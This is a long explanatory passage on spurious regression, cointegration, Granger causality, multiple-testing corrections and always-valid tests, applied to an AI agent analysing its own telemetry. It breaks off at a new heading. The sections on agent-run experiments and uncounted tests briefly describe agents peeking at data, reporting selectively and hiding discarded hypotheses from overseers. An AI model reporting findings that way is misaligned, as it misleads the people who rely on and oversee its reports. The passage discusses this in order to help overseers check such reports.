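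In *Cointegration Analysis*, Hendry (2008) explains that he wanted to show that econometricians understood the problem well enough "to create it at will". Someone who can produce a false result on purpose can also learn to detect it. The comparison with money also shows that when two candidate explanations both drift, a better fit is no evidence for the better explanation. An agent that ranks possible causes of its improvement by R² may just be ranking them by how smoothly they rise.

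### The same error in an agent's record

Several telemetry columns, including cumulative tokens and sessions completed, are running totals. Memory size and the number of stored instructions behave almost like totals if the agent adds notes more often than it deletes them. A quality score may rise over the same weeks because engineers repair the tools or the model improves. Any two of these columns are likely to correlate strongly.

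A reader can reproduce the problem in a spreadsheet, using the decimal digits of π and e in place of random numbers. In this example, an agent's memory file starts empty and grows after each session by the next digit of π, in kilobytes (1, 4, 1, 5, 9 and so on). Its quality score, on a scale up to 1,000, starts at 500 and rises after each session by the next digit of e (7, 1, 8, 2, 8 and so on), so memory has no effect on the score. After 50 sessions, the file is 244 kilobytes and the score is 746.

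The agent regresses the score on memory size over the 50 sessions. It then repeats the regression with the session number as a second explanatory variable, to allow for a steady trend. Finally, it regresses the 50 changes in the score on the 50 changes in memory size. These changes are the two lists of digits.

| Regression | Score points per kilobyte | t | R² | Durbin-Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
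| Levels | 0.92 | 87 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Levels, with session number | 0.39 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Changes | 0.18 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 2.4 |

From the first row alone, the agent would report that each extra kilobyte of notes adds almost a point to its score, with practically no chance of error. It might then start saving as many notes as it can. The regression on changes gives a t of 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.20, which is no longer good evidence of an effect.

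In the middle row, the t-statistic of 1.98 is just below the 5% threshold of 2.01, but the Durbin-Watson statistic is still only 0.30. Subtracting the average growth from a running total of random digits leaves a random walk, and the ordinary t-test does not work on random walks.

### Differencing and removing a trend

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one, which turns a pure random walk back into its independent steps. In Granger and Newbold's simulation, 8% of runs still produced false positives after differencing, which is compatible with the intended 5% given only 100 runs.

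Measurement noise makes differencing less effective. An agent's true quality may drift slowly while an erratic grader adds an independent error to each grade. A grade that is too high by chance then produces a rise followed by a fall, so neighbouring changes tend to have opposite signs. Granger and Newbold simulated series of this kind and found false positives in 7% to 13% of the differenced regressions. The average was about twice the intended 5%, but the rates were far lower than the 64% to 90% they found in levels.

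A more serious problem with differencing is that it removes information about long-run levels. If a new instruction improves an agent's work only after ten sessions, comparing each session's change in instructions with the same session's change in grade will miss the benefit. The relation between changes can even have the opposite sign to the relation between levels. Hendry describes a 1901 study in which the statistician Reginald Hooker found such a reversal between Britain's marriage rate and its trade. Hooker attributed the long-run relation to common drift in population and trade, but he could not have determined from the sign alone which relation was real.

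Granger and Newbold suggested fitting the model in both levels and changes and interpreting the two together, rather than always differencing. In an agent's record, a relation that appears only in levels needs an explanation other than drift before anyone acts on it.

A less drastic alternative is to remove the trend by adding time as an explanatory variable, as in the middle row of the table above. This is the right remedy when a series follows a steady line with temporary departures from it. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) reports 10,000 simulated regressions per setting on series with such trends. Omitting the trend produced very high rates of false positives. Including it, and correcting for autocorrelated errors where necessary, brought the rate close to 5%.

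The choice between the two remedies therefore depends on how a series drifts. Ventosa-Santaulària describes a continuing debate between economists who think economic series have random trends and those who think the trends are fixed lines with occasional breaks. An agent's record can contain both kinds. A memory file, for example, may follow a fixed line with a break if it grows steadily for a month and then drops by half when somebody cleans it out.

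### Unit-root tests and their low power

Analysts can try to settle the question with a unit-root test. An AR(1) series can be written as

yₜ = c + ρyₜ₋₁ + shockₜ

If ρ rises to 1, the series becomes a random walk, and statisticians say that it has a unit root. Subtracting yₜ₋₁ from both sides gives

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = c + (ρ − 1)yₜ₋₁ + shockₜ

The test of David Dickey and Wayne Fuller checks whether the estimated coefficient on yₜ₋₁ in this equation is clearly below zero, as it should be if high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The null hypothesis is that the series is a random walk. If it is, the t-statistic does not follow its usual distribution, so the test needs its own, stricter critical values. An "augmented" version adds past changes in y to the equation to account for other autocorrelation.

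These tests can have low power, meaning a low probability of detecting something that is there. Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, measured the power of such tests on the gap between two related series, using 100 observations. When the gap's autocorrelation was 0.9, so that half of any disturbance disappeared in about seven steps, the augmented test correctly rejected a random walk in only 11% of cases. This is little better than the 5% false alarm rate the test has by design. At an autocorrelation of 0.8, the test correctly rejected a random walk in 31% of cases. The simpler version reached 15% and 59%, but it is reliable only when the series has no further autocorrelation to account for.

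An agent with 100 daily readings will thus often fail to reject a unit root, and it can conclude little from this, because the series may be a random walk or may return to its average too slowly for 100 days to show it. A sudden change, such as a new grader, makes the two cases even harder to tell apart, because a stationary series that jumps to a new level and stays there looks much like a random walk.

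When it is unclear whether a series is a random walk, treating it as one and differencing it protects against false findings but misses some real ones. That is usually reasonable for an agent searching for patterns to act on. It is a poor choice for an overseer who wants to know whether an agent's spending still tracks the work it completes, because differencing removes the long-run relation the overseer needs to check.

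### Cointegration and error correction

A real relation may keep two drifting series close together, just as a lead limits the distance between a dog and its owner wherever they wander. Economists expected such a relation between household income and spending, and Hendry objected that routine differencing would discard such relations. In 1977 he called nonsense regressions "a nonsense problem" that analysts could solve by including suitable past values.

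According to Castle and Hendry, Granger set out to prove that a combination of two series with unit roots must itself have a unit root, but instead found the conditions under which it need not. Two such series are cointegrated if some combination of them, y − βx, is stationary. Each series drifts, but the gap between y and βx keeps returning to its average. Granger and his co-author Robert Engle shared the 2003 Nobel prize in economics, Granger for this work and Engle for other methods.

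Cointegrated series follow an error-correction equation, which in a simple form is

Δyₜ = c + γΔxₜ − λ(yₜ₋₁ − βxₜ₋₁) + shockₜ

where Δ means the change since the previous observation. The term γΔxₜ covers the immediate response to x. The term in brackets is the gap at the previous step, and λ is the share of it that y closes in one step.

An agent might trim its notes so that its memory file averages half a kilobyte per stored instruction. The file size and the instruction count both grow without limit, but the gap between the file size and half the instruction count stays small. If λ, the fraction of the gap closed each session, is 0.2 and the file is 10 kilobytes too large, the file will tend to shrink by 2 kilobytes in the next session and by 1.6 in the one after, provided no instructions are added. A regression on changes alone can't predict this because it has no term for the gap. Engle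 and Granger point out that a model using only differences is therefore misspecified when the series are cointegrated.

In their two-step method, the analyst first regresses y on x in levels to estimate β, then uses the residuals as the gap in the error-correction equation. Granger and Newbold had warned about regressions like the first step, but when the series are cointegrated, it estimates β unusually well. The error in the estimate shrinks roughly like 1/n rather than 1/√n, because any wrong value of β would leave a drifting gap. The ordinary t-statistic from the first step is still unreliable, so the analyst must test whether the residuals are stationary before using them. This test needs stricter thresholds than a test on a single observed series, because least squares makes the residuals as small as possible.

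Engle and Granger found that consumption and income were cointegrated in quarterly American data from 1947 to 1981. The levels regression had an R² of 0.99 and a Durbin-Watson statistic of 0.465, so it would have counted as spurious under the rule of thumb. But 0.465 was above all the 5% critical values in their simulations, the highest of which was 0.386, and other tests also indicated cointegration. In their final equation, consumption closed about 14% of the gap from its long-run relationship with income each quarter.

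Wages and prices over three decades failed the test for a lasting relation, with a Durbin-Watson statistic of 0.0054. Engle and Granger suggested that productivity might be the missing third series. Hendry's British data support this idea, since wages rose almost tenfold relative to prices over about a century, roughly in proportion to productivity. An agent can make the same mistake by leaving out a column. For example, its token use may drift away from the number of tasks it finishes, and the two may show no lasting relation until someone adds average task length.

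Cointegration also assumes that the normal gap stays constant. Castle and Hendry note that if the gap shifts, an error-correction model keeps predicting a return to the old gap. If the agent in the example switched to longer instructions, its model would wrongly forecast a smaller memory file every session.

### What a Granger-causality test shows

An agent may also want to know which of two columns moves first. Granger proposed a test for this in 1969. To test whether reply delays "Granger-cause" errors, the analyst predicts this hour's errors from errors in earlier hours, then adds the delays from earlier hours and checks whether the prediction improves. A significant improvement shows that past delays contain information about future errors that past errors do not. *The dynamic generalized covariance measure for conditional independence testing* (2025) notes that the original definition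 is about prediction.

Granger causality is weaker than the everyday meaning of "cause". *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) gives an example in which a hidden factor affects one series after two steps and another after four. In an agent's record, a failing database might slow replies after two hours and break tool calls after four. Slow replies would then predict broken tool calls two hours later, but speeding up the replies would not prevent them.

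Planning can produce the same pattern. If an agent raises its token budget whenever it sees hard tasks in the queue, higher budgets will come before lower grades, even though cutting the budget would probably make the grades worse.

*Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) suggests discarding pairs of series that predict each other, as a partial check against hidden factors. Under the paper's assumptions, a hidden factor can imitate one-way causation only if it reaches the supposed effect later than the supposed cause and is not correlated with its own past. Server trouble often lasts for hours, so the check would remove some false leads, but it would also discard real feedback, such as errors that cause retries, which cause more errors.

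A negative result does not rule out an effect. If slow replies cause errors within the same hour, then in hourly data the previous hour's delays may not improve predictions of errors.

*Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) warns that the Granger test is reliable only for stationary series, so analysts often difference drifting series before testing them. But when two series are cointegrated, at least one must Granger-cause the other, and that influence may run entirely through the gap between their levels. In the memory example, a test on past changes alone could miss this influence, because the agent trims its file in response to the file's current size, regardless of when it grew.

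## Many tests and repeated looks, 1983 to 2026

Even if every standard error correctly accounts for autocorrelation, an agent that runs many tests will get false positives. A record with twelve columns allows 132 Granger tests, because each column might predict any of the other eleven. If the columns are all unrelated, an average of six or seven of those tests will be significant at the 5% level.

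### How false positives add up

If an analyst runs m tests at significance level α, and every null hypothesis is true, the expected number of false positives is mα. If the tests are also independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

because (1 − α)ᵐ is the probability that all m tests come out negative. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests the family-wise error rate. DelSole and Yang (2010), in *Multivariate Analysis of Regression Patterns*, tabulate it for α = 0.05. It is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. For 132 independent tests it would be 99.9%.

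The British meteorologist Gilbert Walker used this reasoning in 1914 while searching weather records for predictors of the Indian monsoon. His formula can be rearranged to give the stricter threshold each test must meet to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. With ten independent tests, each p-value must be below 0.0051, and with 132 tests, each must be below 0.0004.

### Weather maps and field significance

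Climate scientists often test whether an index correlates with the weather at each of a thousand or more points on a map. DelSole and Yang did this with winter temperatures and an index of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. When they replaced the index with random numbers, the correlations were still statistically significant in parts of the map.

In 1983 the climate scientists Livezey and Chen worked out how many points on a map must be statistically significant before the map as a whole is evidence of an effect. A map that meets that threshold has field significance. Their example correlated 29 years of the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of air pressure linked to El Niño, with the height of a pressure surface in the atmosphere.

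If the points are independent, the number of false positives follows a binomial distribution. With 1,000 points, chance alone makes about 50 significant, and a count above about 62, just over 6% of the map, would be surprising. But neighbouring points have similar weather. If the 1,000 points carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the threshold rises to 4 of the 20, or 20% of the map.

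The effective number of points is hard to know, so Livezey and Chen also used simulation. They replaced the index with random numbers, correlated these with the real weather at every point and counted the significant points. They repeated this many times to find the range of counts to expect by chance. Because the weather data are unchanged, neighbouring points in the simulated maps resemble each other as much as they should. The random numbers should also have the same autocorrelation as the index, or the simulated counts will be too low.

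Some columns in an agent's records are also correlated with each other. When a provider's servers are slow, reply delays, session lengths, timeouts and retries all go up. If the agent's grades happen to correlate with one of these, they will probably correlate with all four, and the agent may mistake this for four separate pieces of evidence.

Field significance applies only to the whole map, but a scientist would also want to know where on the map the changes occurred. In *Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses when conducting multiple tests*, Ventura, Paciorek and Risbey looked for trends in a measure of winter storm activity from 1949 to 1999 at 3,024 points in the Northern Hemisphere. The map was field-significant, with p below 0.001. Ordinary tests at the 5% level picked out 941 points, when chance alone would produce about 151. One standard correction left 338 of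 them and another left 19.

Many climate scientists did not correct for multiple tests. Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, called testing each point in isolation the "dominant approach" in the literature, more than a century after Walker's formula. Stippling means the dots that mark significant points on a map. Wilks warned that false positives form connected patches because neighbouring points resemble each other, and that researchers are then tempted to invent physical explanations for the patches. An agent is at least as likely to be tempted, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any cluster of columns.

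### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg on ten p-values

Suppose an agent tests whether its session grades are related to each of ten other columns. The table below lists invented p-values for these tests from smallest to largest. Its last two columns contain thresholds for two of the corrections.

| Rank | Column tested against grade | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
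| 1 | Model version | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | Tool errors | 0.0040 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | Reply delay | 0.0060 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | Tokens used | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | Hour of day | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | Memory size | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | Day of week | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | Instruction length | 0.22 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | Retries | 0.47 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
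| 10 | Time since restart | 0.81 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Without a correction, the agent would report the first seven.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, and only model version and tool errors pass. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive, is at most 5% because it can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. Holm's version relaxes the threshold after each test that passes, from 0.05/10 to 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and stops at the first that fails. It gives the same guarantee, and reply delay would also pass.

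A limit on the chance of even one mistake is very strict with thousands of tests. Analysts often care more about what share of their findings is false, and the ordinary 5% level doesn't control that. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 tests, of which 20 concern real effects, and it detects all 20. At that level, the other 980 tests will produce about 49 false positives, so about 71% of the agent's roughly 69 findings will be false.

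In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k the threshold k × 0.05/m.
3. Find the lowest row in the table where the p-value is at or below its threshold, and accept that row and every row above it.

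In the table, that row is hour of day, since 0.024 is below 0.025. The agent can therefore report five findings, including tokens used, even though the p-value for tokens used (0.021) is slightly above its own threshold.

The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of findings that are false. If the agent counts every p-value up to 0.024 as a finding, it should expect at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false positives. This cutoff gives five findings, so the estimated false share is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. A cutoff of 0.046 would give seven findings and an estimated false share of 6.6%. The procedure uses the cutoff that gives the most findings while keeping this estimate at or below 5%.

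In the storm data, Benjamini-Hochberg produced the 338 points and Bonferroni produced the 19. Ventura and colleagues point out that someone who reports the 338 can add that fewer than about 17 are likely to be false.

The choice of correction should depend on the consequences of a mistake. An agent looking for ideas that take little effort to test can tolerate one false lead in twenty. An overseer deciding whether to remove a safeguard based on a single finding would be better off with Bonferroni or Holm. Either one has to choose the correction before seeing the results, because trying several corrections and reporting the longest list of findings adds another search through the results.

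All these procedures also require valid p-values. In the earlier example of reply delays and errors, ignoring autocorrelation gave a p-value below one in ten million, which would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for half a million tests.

### What happens when the tests are correlated

The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold however the tests are related, but both corrections become too strict when the tests overlap. If all ten tests are identical, no correction is needed, but Bonferroni still divides the threshold by ten.

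The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. In 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that a stricter version works under any dependence. It divides every threshold by

c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

which is 2.93 for ten tests and about 8.6 for 3,024. In the table, only model version survives, so this version is even stricter than Bonferroni here. A list with more small p-values can give the opposite result.

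Ventura and colleagues compared the procedures on simulated data with correlations like those of real climate data. The plain Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept the false discovery rate below its target even though the tests weren't independent. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure did too, but it missed so many real effects that they judged it too conservative to be useful. Wilks also recommends plain Benjamini-Hochberg for maps.

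This is reassuring for an agent whose columns are correlated in a similar way, but the false discovery rate is an average over many searches, and correlated columns produce false positives in groups. An agent might report no false findings in nineteen searches and almost nothing but false findings in the twentieth, and the average would still look acceptable.

### Butter production and the S&P 500

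In *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*, Leinweber (1995) looked for the silliest possible predictor of the American stock market. He searched a United Nations database covering 140 countries for series that matched about ten year-end values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Butter production in Bangladesh gave an R² of 0.75. Adding American butter and cheese raised it to 0.95, and adding the sheep populations of both countries raised it to 0.99, but the model was useless outside the years he had fitted.

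Leinweber attributed his R² of 0.75, a correlation of 0.87, to the search, but drift must have helped a great deal. When Yule compared samples of ten values from unrelated random walks whose successive steps were correlated, 37% of the correlations were beyond ±0.9. If annual butter production and share prices behave at all like Yule's series, Leinweber would have needed to search only a few series to find a correlation that strong. An agent that searches for correlations between the levels of drifting columns in its records makes both errors, and correcting for the number of tests fixes only the one caused by searching.

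He also fitted a ninth-degree polynomial to ten year-end values, with the date as its only input. A polynomial of that degree can pass exactly through any ten points, so it matched all ten values. It then predicted that the index would end 1993 at −64,311. After he added the true 1993 value and refitted the curve, it predicted +82,931 for 1994.

One of his warnings understates the danger. He writes that if 100 regressions are significant at the 95% level, five of them are there by chance. But five is the number of significant results to expect from 100 regressions run on unrelated data. Among 100 significant regressions, any number could be false, and after a search like his, nearly all of them would be.

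### White's Reality Check

The econometrician Halbert White wanted a test for the winner of a search. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, took as his null hypothesis that the best model found is no better than a simple benchmark. His method works like this:

1. Calculate each model's advantage over the benchmark on each day, and average it over the whole record.
2. Note the largest of these averages.
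3. Make an artificial record by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one, using the same days for every model.
4. Recalculate each model's average on the artificial record and subtract its average on the real record, which removes any true advantage. Note the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of these results that are larger than the one from step 2.

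The blocks preserve much of the autocorrelation, and using the same days for every model preserves the overlap between models. Bonferroni ignores that overlap.

White tried the method on daily S&P 500 returns. He took 29 trading indicators, such as recent price changes and moving averages, and built a model from every possible set of three, 3,654 in all. Over 758 trading days, the best model predicted the direction of the market correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when tested as if it were the only model, and 0.204 under the Reality Check.

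A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654 and given the maximum p-value of 1. The Reality Check gave 0.204, a far less severe correction, because so many of the models shared indicators. By Walker's formula, a best p-value of 0.0036 also becomes 0.204 after about 63 independent tests, so in this sense the 3,654 models were equivalent to roughly 63 independent tests.

An agent that compares thousands of prompts or settings with its current setup could use the same method. It wouldn't have to store every model's results, because White shows that a later analyst can continue a search with only the best result so far, the artificial maxima, the random draws used to produce them, and the original data and benchmark. But the calculation has to cover every model anyone tried, including the failures.

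### A higher threshold for stock-market factors

In finance, most failed tests of factors are missing from the published record. A factor is a measure, such as a company's size or debt, that is supposed to explain why some shares earn more than others. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *…and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 factors in 313 papers. Most had passed the usual test, a t-statistic above about 2, which is appropriate only when a single factor has been tried.

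They applied the corrections to the published t-statistics year by year. By 2012 a new factor needed a t-statistic of 3.78 under Bonferroni. Under Benjamini-Yekutieli it needed 2.78 for a false discovery rate of 5% and 3.39 for 1%.

Those figures assume that researchers tested only the factors in the sample. Journals rarely publish a factor that doesn't work, so Harvey and colleagues estimated the number of missing tests from the distribution of published t-statistics. They concluded that 71% of all factors tried were missing. Allowing for these raised the Bonferroni threshold to 4.01 and the 5% Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold to 3.18. They recommended a t-statistic of at least 3.0 for new factors. They would accept a somewhat lower one for factors derived from a theory, but thought 2.0 was too low even for those.

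Harvey and colleagues also concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Other finance researchers dispute this, because the published t-statistics are spread too widely to be noise alone. Even if most of the earlier discoveries were real, the next factor should have to meet a higher threshold because so many people have searched.

Harvey and colleagues considered new data the cleanest test of a factor, but in finance those data can take years to accumulate. An agent that completes 50 sessions a day could collect several hundred new observations within a week or two.

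### Repeated looks at a growing record

An agent can also test a single hypothesis many times by rechecking it whenever new data arrive. Suppose it compares a new model with an old one after every session and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. Each test may be valid for someone who looks only once, but the agent reports the smallest p-value it has seen as if it were the only one.

If the null hypothesis is true and the observations are independent, ten evenly spaced looks give about a 19% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The chance is about 37% for 100 looks and about 53% for 1,000. It rises more slowly than under Walker's formula because consecutive looks share most of their data.

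They never stop rising, though. Let zₙ be the mean of the first n observations divided by its standard error. Under the null hypothesis it behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution, and its correlation with the value at a later time N is

√(n/N)

When the record has grown a hundredfold, the correlation between the earlier and later z is only 0.1. The old data now make up 1% of the total, so the later z is almost a new draw, with a new 5% chance of landing beyond ±1.96. If the record grows without end, there will be endlessly many of these nearly new draws, and one will eventually cross ±1.96 or any other fixed threshold.

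The test here is valid at any record length chosen in advance, but it fails because the agent uses the result to decide when to stop. This differs from the falling p-values of a spurious regression, where the test is invalid at every record length.

An analyst who can plan a small number of looks can control the false positive rate with a stricter fixed threshold. With five evenly spaced looks, for example, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at each look keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. An agent that checks after every session for an unknown number of weeks needs a method that doesn't require a planned end.

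### Always-valid p-values and e-values

An always-valid p-value is one that an analyst can check as often as they like. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value ever falls to 0.05 or below is at most 5%.

One way to get such a p-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose an agent's tasks come in similar pairs. For each pair, a coin toss assigns one task to the new version of the agent and the other to the old, and the agent records which version earned the higher grade. If the versions are equally good in every respect, the new one wins half the time.

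The bettor starts with $1. After each pair, their money is multiplied by 1.2 if the new version won and by 0.8 if it lost. Under the null hypothesis the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

The bettor's money is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching $20. The game is fair, so the expected final amount is at most $1 whatever the stopping rule. If q is the probability of ever reaching $20, then 20q is at most 1, so q is at most 1/20. An agent can therefore check after every pair and report a difference as soon as the e-value reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive. Dividing 1 by the highest e-value so far gives an always-valid p-value.

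This freedom means the agent may need more data. If the new version wins 60 of the first 100 pairs, a one-sided test planned for exactly 100 pairs gives a p-value of about 0.03. The e-value is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. If that is the highest so far, the always-valid p-value is 0.13. At the same winning rate, the e-value would reach 20 after about 150 pairs in total.

The guarantee also depends on the bet being fair at every step, given everything that has happened so far. The coin toss makes it fair here, because a slow server is equally likely to hurt either version. Comparing last month's sessions with this month's involves no coin toss, and because bad sessions cluster, a bettor can then make money even when the versions are equally good. E-values correct for repeated looks but not, by themselves, for autocorrelation.

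### Experiments run by agents

Lindon, of Netflix, proposed in *ERCIM News* in 2026 that agents use these methods when they run experiments. He starts with the canary test, in which a company sends a software update to a small random group of devices before everyone else gets it. Engineers compare these devices with others still on the old version, often on hundreds of measures at once, and withdraw the update if something gets worse. They can't wait for a planned sample size because delay exposes users to any fault in the update.

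When a canary test fails, somebody has to find the lines of code responsible. Lindon describes an agent that reads the changes, guesses the cause, edits the code and runs another canary test, repeating this until the fault is gone. An agent could also use this loop to research users, choosing each experiment based on the result of the previous one.

His proposal has three parts. Always-valid tests let the agent stop an experiment at any time. The agent can apply the e-BH procedure across the many measures in one experiment, which works like Benjamini-Hochberg but uses e-values instead of p-values. With ten measures and a 5% false discovery rate, a lone finding needs an e-value of 200, but if five measures reach 40, the agent can report all five. The 5% limit holds under any dependence between the measures, without the extra divisor in Benjamini-Yekutieli.

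The third part covers a series of experiments with no fixed end. The agent can't sort all the p-values because some don't exist yet, so it needs an online procedure, which sets each threshold before the result arrives. In the simplest kind, the first test might get a threshold of 0.025, and each later test half the threshold of the one before. The thresholds never add up to more than the total allowance of 0.05, but after ten tests they are very hard to meet. Online procedures for the false discovery rate restore part of the allowance after each discovery, so an agent that keeps making discoveries can keep testing.

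Lindon wants this mainly because an agent builds on its findings. A person who misreads one experiment may produce one wrong report, but an agent that does so may plan its next twenty experiments around the mistake. He also notes that an agent that optimizes for finding an answer will peek at the data and report selectively even if it doesn't intend to.

These arguments are convincing for canary tests, where devices are assigned at random and the software can log every comparison. Lindon goes too far in calling formal guarantees "the only protection available", since repeating an experiment on new users also protects against a chance result. His article is a proposal and gives no measurements of how often agents report false findings with or without these methods.

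### When nobody knows the number of tests

Most of the corrections above need m, the number of tests, or at least a complete list of the tests. *Backtesting*, an article about evaluating trading strategies, notes that investors have to assume a number of earlier tests to correct a result. The number they assume can change whether the result passes. For example, a t-statistic of 3.0 has a p-value of 0.0027, which passes a Bonferroni correction for 18 tests but fails one for 19.

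An agent seems at first to have an advantage over a profession of economists, because software can log every test it runs. If the agent ran 400 tests and reported the best three, an overseer with the log can set m, the number of tests to correct for, to 400.

But the log doesn't contain the comparisons the agent made by reading. Suppose it looks through a table of 1,000 sessions, notices that grades seem low after midnight, and runs one test, which gives a p-value of 0.01. The log records one test, so m = 1. If grades had looked low on Mondays, or after long tasks, or since the last update, the agent would have tested that instead. *P values and the search for significance* (2017) warns that informally selecting whatever seems interesting after seeing the data can invalidate a p-value, just as running many tests can.

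The overseer also cannot rely on counting everything the agent might have noticed. Twelve columns, each split at any of ten values, make 120 possible comparisons. Letting the agent pick any of 30 start dates raises the total to 3,600, and rules for excluding odd sessions would multiply it again. Many of these comparisons are nearly identical, so a Bonferroni correction for the full count would dismiss almost every finding, while any smaller number would be a guess. The Reality Check would account for the overlap, but it requires a full list of the comparisons.

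Memory between sessions makes it even harder to count how many tests were run. An agent may search its record on Monday and save a note that "long instructions lower grades", without saying how many other ideas it discarded. On Thursday it reads the note, tests the claim on the same record and finds it significant. The claim then looks like a hypothesis fixed in advance, both to the agent and to anyone who reads only Thursday's log.

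Harvey and colleagues could estimate how many tests in finance had gone unreported because they had 316 published results to work from. An overseer with one finding from one agent has no such distribution. If the overseer can rerun the agent, they can replay its whole search on records that contain no real effect and count how often it reports an effect anyway. This doesn't require knowing m, the number of tests the agent ran.

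## Robust errors, placebo tests and surrogate series, 1987 to 2021

An overseer who replays an analysis on records that contain no real effect needs those records to drift and cluster as much as the real one. Economists and neuroscientists have found several ways to make such records. The older remedy for drift and clustering in economics was to keep the ordinary test and widen its standard error.

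### Newey-West standard errors

The full formula for the variance of a mean relies on noisy estimates at long lags and can even give a negative result. Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, which appeared in the journal *Econometrica* in 1987, gave a formula that can never be negative. It reduces the weight on each lag in a straight line until it reaches zero:

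Ω̂ = Γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/L) Γ̂ⱼ, summing over j from 1 to L

Here Γ̂ⱼ is the estimated autocovariance at lag j, which is the autocorrelation times the variance, and L is the length of the lag window. Dividing Ω̂ by the number of readings gives the variance of the mean. For a regression slope, the analyst multiplies each residual by that reading's distance from the average x and applies the formula to these products.

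The analyst doesn't have to assume a particular form for the series, such as AR(1), but does have to choose L. *Time Series Econometrics*, the notes for an American Economic Association course, gives a common rule of thumb from the 1990s, L = 0.75 × n^(1/3), but adds that it needs updating.

This window is very short. In the earlier example of 720 hourly reply delays with an autocorrelation of 0.9, the rule gives a window of 7 hours, but a slow spell can easily last a day. Dependence inflates the variance of the mean by a factor of 19, but the Newey-West formula with L = 7 gives a factor of about 5.6, even if every autocorrelation is known exactly. The standard error is then little more than half what it should be, and a test at the 5% level would give false positives about 29% of the time.

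In *HAR Inference*, Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018) measured the problem in simulations with weaker dependence. The textbook method gave false positives in nearly 14% of cases for the mean of 200 readings with an autocorrelation of 0.7. For regressions, the rates were 11.4% with moderate dependence and 18.0% with high.

A longer window captures more of the dependence but makes the estimate noisier by giving more weight to long lags. The usual threshold of 1.96 does not account for this noise. Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) worked out the distribution of the test statistic when the window is a fixed proportion of the record. This "fixed-b" theory gives higher thresholds for longer windows.

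Lazarus and colleagues recommend combining those thresholds with a window of 1.3 × √n, which raises L from 5 to 19 for 200 readings. They found that this combination greatly reduced false positives with little loss of power. Using a window as long as the record would be a mistake in most cases. In their example with an autocorrelation of 0.7, doing so reduced power by up to 23 percentage points, compared with 3 for the textbook method.

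In the 720-hour record, the newer rule gives a window of 35 hours and a factor of 14, which is much closer to 19. But Lazarus and colleagues designed the rule for dependence no stronger than an autocorrelation of 0.7. Müller (2014) notes in *HAC Corrections for Strongly Autocorrelated Time Series* that corrections of this kind perform poorly in small samples with strong autocorrelation. They also fail for a regression between random walks, because no window is long enough for the autocorrelations to fade.

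### The design effect

Telemetry often comes in groups, such as the sessions of one day or one customer. If the groups are independent, the analyst can ignore the order of sessions within each group and use a simpler correction.

Suppose a day has m sessions, each grade has variance σ², and any two grades from the same day have correlation ρ. The variance of the day's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

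mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent grades it would be mσ². Adding up independent days and dividing by the squared number of sessions doesn't change the bracket, so the variance of the overall mean is also too small by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This is the design effect. Dividing the number of sessions by it gives the effective sample size.

Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. An agent that runs 50 sessions a day for two weeks has 700 grades. If ρ is 0.1, meaning differences between days account for a tenth of the variance, the design effect is 5.9 and the effective sample size is 119. Running 500 sessions a day would raise the effective sample size only to 138. It can't exceed 140, the number of days divided by ρ, so the agent needs more days to learn more about its long-run average.

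A comparison of two models has the same problem if the two models run on different days. If the agent splits each day's sessions evenly between the models, good and bad days affect both equally and cancel out of the difference. The factor is then 1 − ρ, or 0.9, so the comparison is slightly more precise than it would be with independent sessions.

The formula assumes that days are independent. An outage lasting from Monday to Wednesday breaks this assumption, and so does any slow drift in the agent's quality.

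### Invented state laws

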